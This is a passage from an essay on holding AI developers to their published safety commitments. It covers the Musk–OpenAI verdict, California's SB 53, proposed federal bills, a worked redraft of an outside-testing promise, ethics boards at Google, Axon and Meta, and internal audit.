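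The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The case reached a jury, so a donor can at least sometimes get such a claim to trial. But Musk had given a great deal of money, helped found the organisation and could afford years of litigation. A person who gave nothing and merely believed what OpenAI said would have a much weaker claim to standing. Musk also runs a competing developer, so his interest in stopping OpenAI differed from the public's.

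The jury's reason should concern anyone else who relies on a promise. Because an organisation can move away from its purpose gradually, a donor who waits for an unmistakable breach may miss the time limit for suing.

After the verdict, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had to ask Attorney General Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which some of OpenAI's directors held shares, and whether the company had withheld details from his office. The coalition could gather evidence and put pressure on him, but it could not make him open a case.

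### Whether punishment leads companies to promise less

One objection to enforcing published commitments through SB 53 and deception law is that it could leave the public with weaker promises and less information. A developer that promises ten outside tests and completes nine could face a penalty, while a rival that promises two and completes both would not. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise companies to promise less.

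Anthropic's documents give the objection some support. The company calls its RSP "our voluntary framework" and covers legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and handles the definition in laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. OpenAI also has a separate governance document for regulators. Keeping these documents separate lets a company keep its legal duties narrow while making broader promises in a document it calls voluntary.

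There is also an innocent explanation. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the RSP focused on the risks it considers most important, and a document that followed the definitions in every state and country would be hard to read. SB 53 did not cause developers to start weakening their commitments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all loosened parts of their frameworks in the first half of 2025, before California had passed the law. Anthropic also did not list fear of fines among its reasons for dropping the duty to pause.

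It is also uncertain whether the separation protects Anthropic legally. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP arguably fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. Even if a court accepted that only the compliance document counts as the framework, SB 53 would still forbid misleading statements about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, including statements in the RSP. Anthropic could then be liable for misdescribing its conduct in the RSP, but perhaps not for failing to follow the policy.

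Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. This partly answers the objection that developers will avoid making promises, since a developer that finds a promise too demanding can publicly withdraw it without penalty. But the same freedom makes the promise less useful to anyone relying on it.

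A better answer is to set the minimum content of safety promises by law. A company gains nothing by deleting a promise to assess cyber risks if the EU requires the assessment anyway. Its rivals have to do the same, so it has less reason to fear that caution will put it behind. Anthropic makes a related argument in the RSP, that outside bodies overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice.

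Minimum rules remove a company's incentive to stay silent about what the law requires, but not its incentive to avoid promising more. Regulators may also set the minimum too low or fail to update it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying strict penalties to the required content and treating additional promises more leniently, for example by letting a company withdraw one after 60 days' public notice. A company that secretly broke an additional promise would still be liable for deception.

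### The federal bills

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that month that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main differences |
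|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable to third parties for models' unintended actions and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

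The MONITOR Act would affect developers most clearly at launch. A regulator that can only block a release has to notice the danger and act beforehand. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait for the regulator, so a slow or understaffed one delays the product. The wait could protect the public from a rushed launch, but it could also hold back a safe model or favour large companies that can afford a long review.

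A regulator can combine approval with later enforcement, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. It reviews devices before sale and can later order label changes or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong, but points out that most of the AI devices it has authorised are narrow systems whose performance its staff can still assess. A regulator of general-purpose models would have a harder job.

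The SAFE AI Act would do the most for people outside the company, because its liability rule would apply directly to third parties harmed by a model. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and its sponsors have circulated only a draft. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bill it has not passed will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

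## How to draft a commitment that its maker can keep

Until Congress acts, the strength of many safety commitments will depend on the developers' own staff. Suppose a policy adviser receives this draft from the communications department: "We will complete outside testing before release." The company could keep this promise by paying a consultant to test the model for an afternoon. It could also break it unnoticed, because the draft omits who arranges the tests, which models need them and what counts as a release.

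The adviser can fix this with six additions. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real drafter should replace them after asking a testing laboratory what it would do and charge.

### Redrafting one promise

The adviser should begin with whoever has the decision right.

> Only the chief executive may approve a release. The board has resolved that the chief executive will not approve one until an outside laboratory has finished its tests.

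This takes little work if the chief executive already makes the decision. The main task is changing the release software so that no engineer can switch a model on without a recorded approval. A launch might also have to wait a day if the chief executive is unreachable.

The rule then needs a trigger that leaves little to argue about.

> The rule covers any model that scores at least five points higher than the last tested model on a named public test, or that we trained with at least twice as much computation as that model. The laboratory gets 20 working days, starting when it receives the version we intend to release. Release means giving access to anyone outside the company or to more than 200 employees.

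Each new model is compared with the last one tested because the company could otherwise release three models in a row, each four points better than the one before, and end up 12 points ahead without testing any of them.

Testing for 20 working days takes 28 calendar days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so testing would take up about a quarter of the interval. Testing delays the launch by less than 28 days if the company does other launch work at the same time. For example, if documentation and customer preparation take 18 days anyway, testing adds only ten. Late changes to the model cause further delay, because a new version needs the full 20 working days again unless the laboratory agrees to a shorter retest.

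The laboratory also needs chips and people.

> For each test, we reserve computation equal to 1% of the model's training run, on the same type of chip, and four engineers with no other duties. The head of testing can use both without further approval.

If the training run used $500 million of computing, the reserve would cost $5 million. Four engineers working for four weeks would use 16 engineer-weeks that the company would rather spend on products.

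The next addition protects the text itself.

> Five of our seven directors must approve any change to this commitment, including this sentence. We publish the proposed wording 60 days before the vote. A change does not apply to any model already in training on the day we publish it.

A change now needs five votes, so three directors can block it. In Delaware this requirement has to go in the company's bylaws or charter, because four directors could repeal a board resolution. But the company also cannot quickly correct a bad rule. Even after voting to change it, the company has to apply the old rule to any model that was in training when it published the proposal.

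An outsider should then have some power over the launch.

> The laboratory issues a certificate when it has run the agreed tests with the access we promised. If the laboratory objects to the release, we delay the launch another 15 working days while the board's safety committee considers the objection. The committee publishes its answer before the launch.

This lets the laboratory block a release if testing is incomplete, but only delay it if the laboratory thinks the model isn't safe enough. The laboratory knows better than anyone whether it finished its tests, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on benefits and safeguards it may not have studied. Few companies would agree to a full veto on safety, though some people would want one, and a laboratory with that power would face heavy pressure from the company's investors.

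If there is an objection, the process takes 35 working days (49 calendar days), nearly half the interval between major releases. A slow laboratory could make it longer, so the contract should name a second one to take over if the first misses its deadline.

Finally, the promise needs a remedy.

> If we release a covered model without a certificate, we will withdraw it within 48 hours, explain within seven days what happened, and give all revenue from the release to a fund for outside testing.

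A fixed penalty may be too small to deter a company from skipping a test. If the model brings in an extra $3 million a day and testing delays its release by ten days, the company gains $30 million by skipping the test and is still $20 million ahead after a $10 million penalty. Requiring the company to give up the revenue removes that gain. The laboratory's contract can let it sue for the money, but US courts often refuse to enforce payments that look like punishments, so the drafter should not rely on the money alone. Withdrawing the model is the more useful remedy if it runs on the company's own servers, although customers then have two days to find another.

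### Designing a board that can object

A laboratory that tests one model at a time may miss a whole category of risk that the company has neglected, and nobody has asked it about a planned military partnership. A standing ethics board could consider both the neglected risk and the partnership. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants one: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources.

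"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" suggests that such a board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. A board can take on several of these responsibilities, but a part-time one will struggle to review risk management, which takes a lot of time and expertise that most members lack. Overseeing releases is probably the best use of a small board because each release requires a definite decision that the board can influence.

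The legal structure largely determines whether the board can bind the company. If the board is a separate legal entity, a contract can make its decisions binding and set penalties for ignoring them. An internal board gets information more easily, but management or the directors can disband it. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with binding powers, because it would reduce the companies' own power. They also say that such a board cannot physically force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract. The claim about legal consequences is slightly too pessimistic, since courts sometimes order a party to do what it promised.

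They recommend that a special committee choose the board's first members and that the board choose later ones. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. A member should never be removed because the company disliked a decision.

A board's voting rules can matter as much as its members. *How to design an AI ethics board* warns that requiring a high majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. A missed quorum holds up a launch if the board has to approve each release, but lets the launch go ahead if the board has to object to stop it. The contract could also allow the company's directors to override the board if at least the same share of them vote to do so. If seven of nine ethics board members (78%) objected, six of seven directors would have to vote to override them.

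A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage over it. Paying several years in advance through a trust reduces that leverage.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Three companies have tried quite different combinations of these choices.

| Choice | Google's council, 2019 | Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Considering hard questions under Google's AI principles | Advising on policing technology | Deciding appeals about posts and recommending policies |
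| Structure | Outside advisers | Outside advisers whom the company had to consult | A separate company, set up by a trust and under contract to Meta |
| Members | Eight, for one year | About a dozen | 11 to 40, for three-year terms |
| Decisions | Advice | Advice | Binding on posts, advisory on policy |
| Resources | Four planned meetings | $5,000 a year per member, and $5,000 per meeting | Full-time staff and funding paid in advance |

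Google announced its external AI advisory council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April. According to Time, one invited member declined within a week, and staff petitioned against another. Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council couldn't function as Google wanted "in the current environment". A formation committee that consulted staff might have found the objections before the announcement. But even an uncontroversial council would have had little power. Walker wrote that it would "consider" challenges and provide perspectives, but didn't mention any decision that would have to wait for it.

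Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had a more influential AI ethics board. On the board's advice, the company kept facial recognition off its cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, days after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to place such drones in schools and other public places. Nine members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that their role was only advisory but complained that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

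Axon paused the project and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). So the resignations had an effect that the vote did not, but members can resign only once. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that an Axon executive vice president leads the replacement council, that its operating principles are not on Axon's website, and that Axon bought a military drone maker the following year. Axon told The Markup that the armed drone was still an early concept and needed substantial ethical work first.

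The duty to consult failed because nothing happened when Axon ignored it. A better version would bar the company from announcing a product until 30 days after the board received the full proposal, and let the board publish its advice the day of the announcement. This would not have stopped Axon, but anyone reading about the drones could also have read that most of its advisers opposed even a small trial.

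The charter of Meta's Oversight Board (2023) requires Meta to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. The trustees may not remove a member because of a ruling, and changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. Meta therefore cannot change the board's powers alone, which is better protection than most AI safety commitments have.

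The board's power over policy is much weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that in September 2026 the board ordered Facebook to remove faked videos of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. But it could only recommend changes to the rules that had left the two videos up. Meta has carried out about 75% of the board's recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good rate for advice, although the figure counts easy and hard recommendations equally. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) was still asking for public measures of how well Meta protects elections, a request it had made after Brazil's 2022 vote.

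Money is another limit. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta funds the trust at least six years in advance and cannot take the money back, but it can decide not to add more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in 2026 that the company had cut the board's budget and might stop paying after 2028. Meta then added enough to keep the board going through 2028. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, puts the total so far at more than $280 million for over 200 binding rulings, or about $1.4 million a ruling, though the money also pays for the board's recommendations.

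An AI developer could copy the charter's protections but not the board's timetable. The board can take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. With a major model released every 110 days, a verdict might arrive after the next model was already on sale. Losing an argument about one post does Meta little harm, whereas delaying a major model may cost a developer tens of millions of dollars. The board's record is therefore better evidence that companies will accept binding rulings on small questions than that they would accept them on releases. The redraft stays closer to the small questions by limiting the laboratory's veto to whether the tests are complete.

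### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Somebody inside the company also has to check that the company follows the text of its commitment. In most large companies, an internal audit team examines whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors instead of management. As Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the team tells part-time directors how much they can trust what executives report.

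Internal audit is part of the three lines of defence, a scheme that banks in particular use. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create a risk and have to manage it. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff who help them and challenge their work. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two.

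For the testing promise, the product manager would deliver the model to the laboratory on time, and a compliance officer would confirm that the certificate arrived before approval. The auditors would later compare the date of each certificate with the date the model went live. A similar check at Microsoft could have exposed the missing approval for its 2022 test of GPT-4 in India.

Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits, such as checking who approved a release, as low in cost and friction. Audits of models, by contrast, are expensive, can hold up launches and go out of date quickly. The auditors should therefore leave the testing to the laboratory and check whether the company waited for the tests before releasing the model. They should check each release within 30 days, because the company might release three models between annual audits.

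Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines scheme reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but perceived risk is a poor substitute for actual risk. Critics also argue that when several groups are responsible, each may assume that another has done the checking. Naming one compliance officer for each certificate reduces that danger. Management can also gain informal influence over auditors, so the directors should set the head of audit's pay, and any dismissal should require their consent.

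### When a promise binds too tightly

A company that follows the redraft could still regret it. Its rules may be wrong, an emergency may need a faster response, or a rival without such rules may get ahead.

The trigger already contains a likely mistake. Suppose the last tested model scored 97 out of 100 on the named test. No later model can score five points higher, so the score condition will never apply again. If developers improve their models through better methods without doubling the computation, the computation condition won't apply either, and the promise will require nothing even though it still looks intact. Anthropic's experience with its early thresholds suggests that such problems are common.

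An expiry date is a good remedy if it applies only to the details of the promise, such as the name of the test and the five-point margin. If the whole promise lapses after two years, the company can wait it out, and the date may fall just before its most dangerous launch. If the directors haven't agreed on new details by the time the old ones expire, every new model should need a certificate, which would give the company a strong reason to update the rule on time.

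A more serious objection is that the redraft could delay an urgent repair. Suppose criminals find a way to make a model already on sale attack hospital computers, and the company has a repaired version that is also much more capable. Under the redraft, the repaired version needs 20 working days of testing while customers keep using the dangerous one. The company could withdraw the old model, but some hospitals may depend on it. The redraft therefore needs an exception for emergencies.

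> The chief executive may release a replacement without a certificate if it fixes a serious danger in a model already in use and two non-executive directors agree. The laboratory receives the replacement the same day and tests it afterwards. We publish our reasons within seven days.

The emergency exception should not mention competition or "urgent business needs", because a company in a race can always find an urgent business need. Publishing the reasons for each use of the exception lets outsiders notice if the company declares three emergencies in a year and each coincides with a rival's launch. Similarly, the Oversight Board's bylaws require two days' notice of a remote meeting but waive it if an emergency is imminent.

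The argument about rivals depends on what the promise delays. A test before release delays sales, but the company can keep training its next model, so ten extra days per launch don't add up to a growing research gap. A promise to stop training would set the company back much more. Schuett notes that rushing can also hurt a company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Those mistakes weren't safety failures, so the example shows only that being early isn't always profitable. A small developer whose customers switch easily could still lose a lot of business during a ten-day delay.

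Such a developer could make part of the promise conditional on rivals' behavior, as Anthropic has done with its duty to delay. For example, the testing period could fall from 20 working days to ten if one of three named rivals releases an equally capable model without outside tests. The laboratory should decide from public information whether that has happened, since the company would be tempted to conclude too readily that it had.

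The testing period also needs a minimum length. If two developers each promise to test for one day less than the other, they will soon not be testing at all. If each of five developers promises to test for 40 days once the others promise the same, all five may wait forever. They could instead sign a single agreement that takes effect once three have signed, as many treaties do. They would need legal advice first, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals about when to launch products.

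A chief executive may refuse parts of even this version. The adviser can accept a shorter test, because a ten-day test with a certificate is still worth having. Compromising on the amendment rule would be worse, because without it the company could agree to all 20 days and then delete the requirement the week before a launch.
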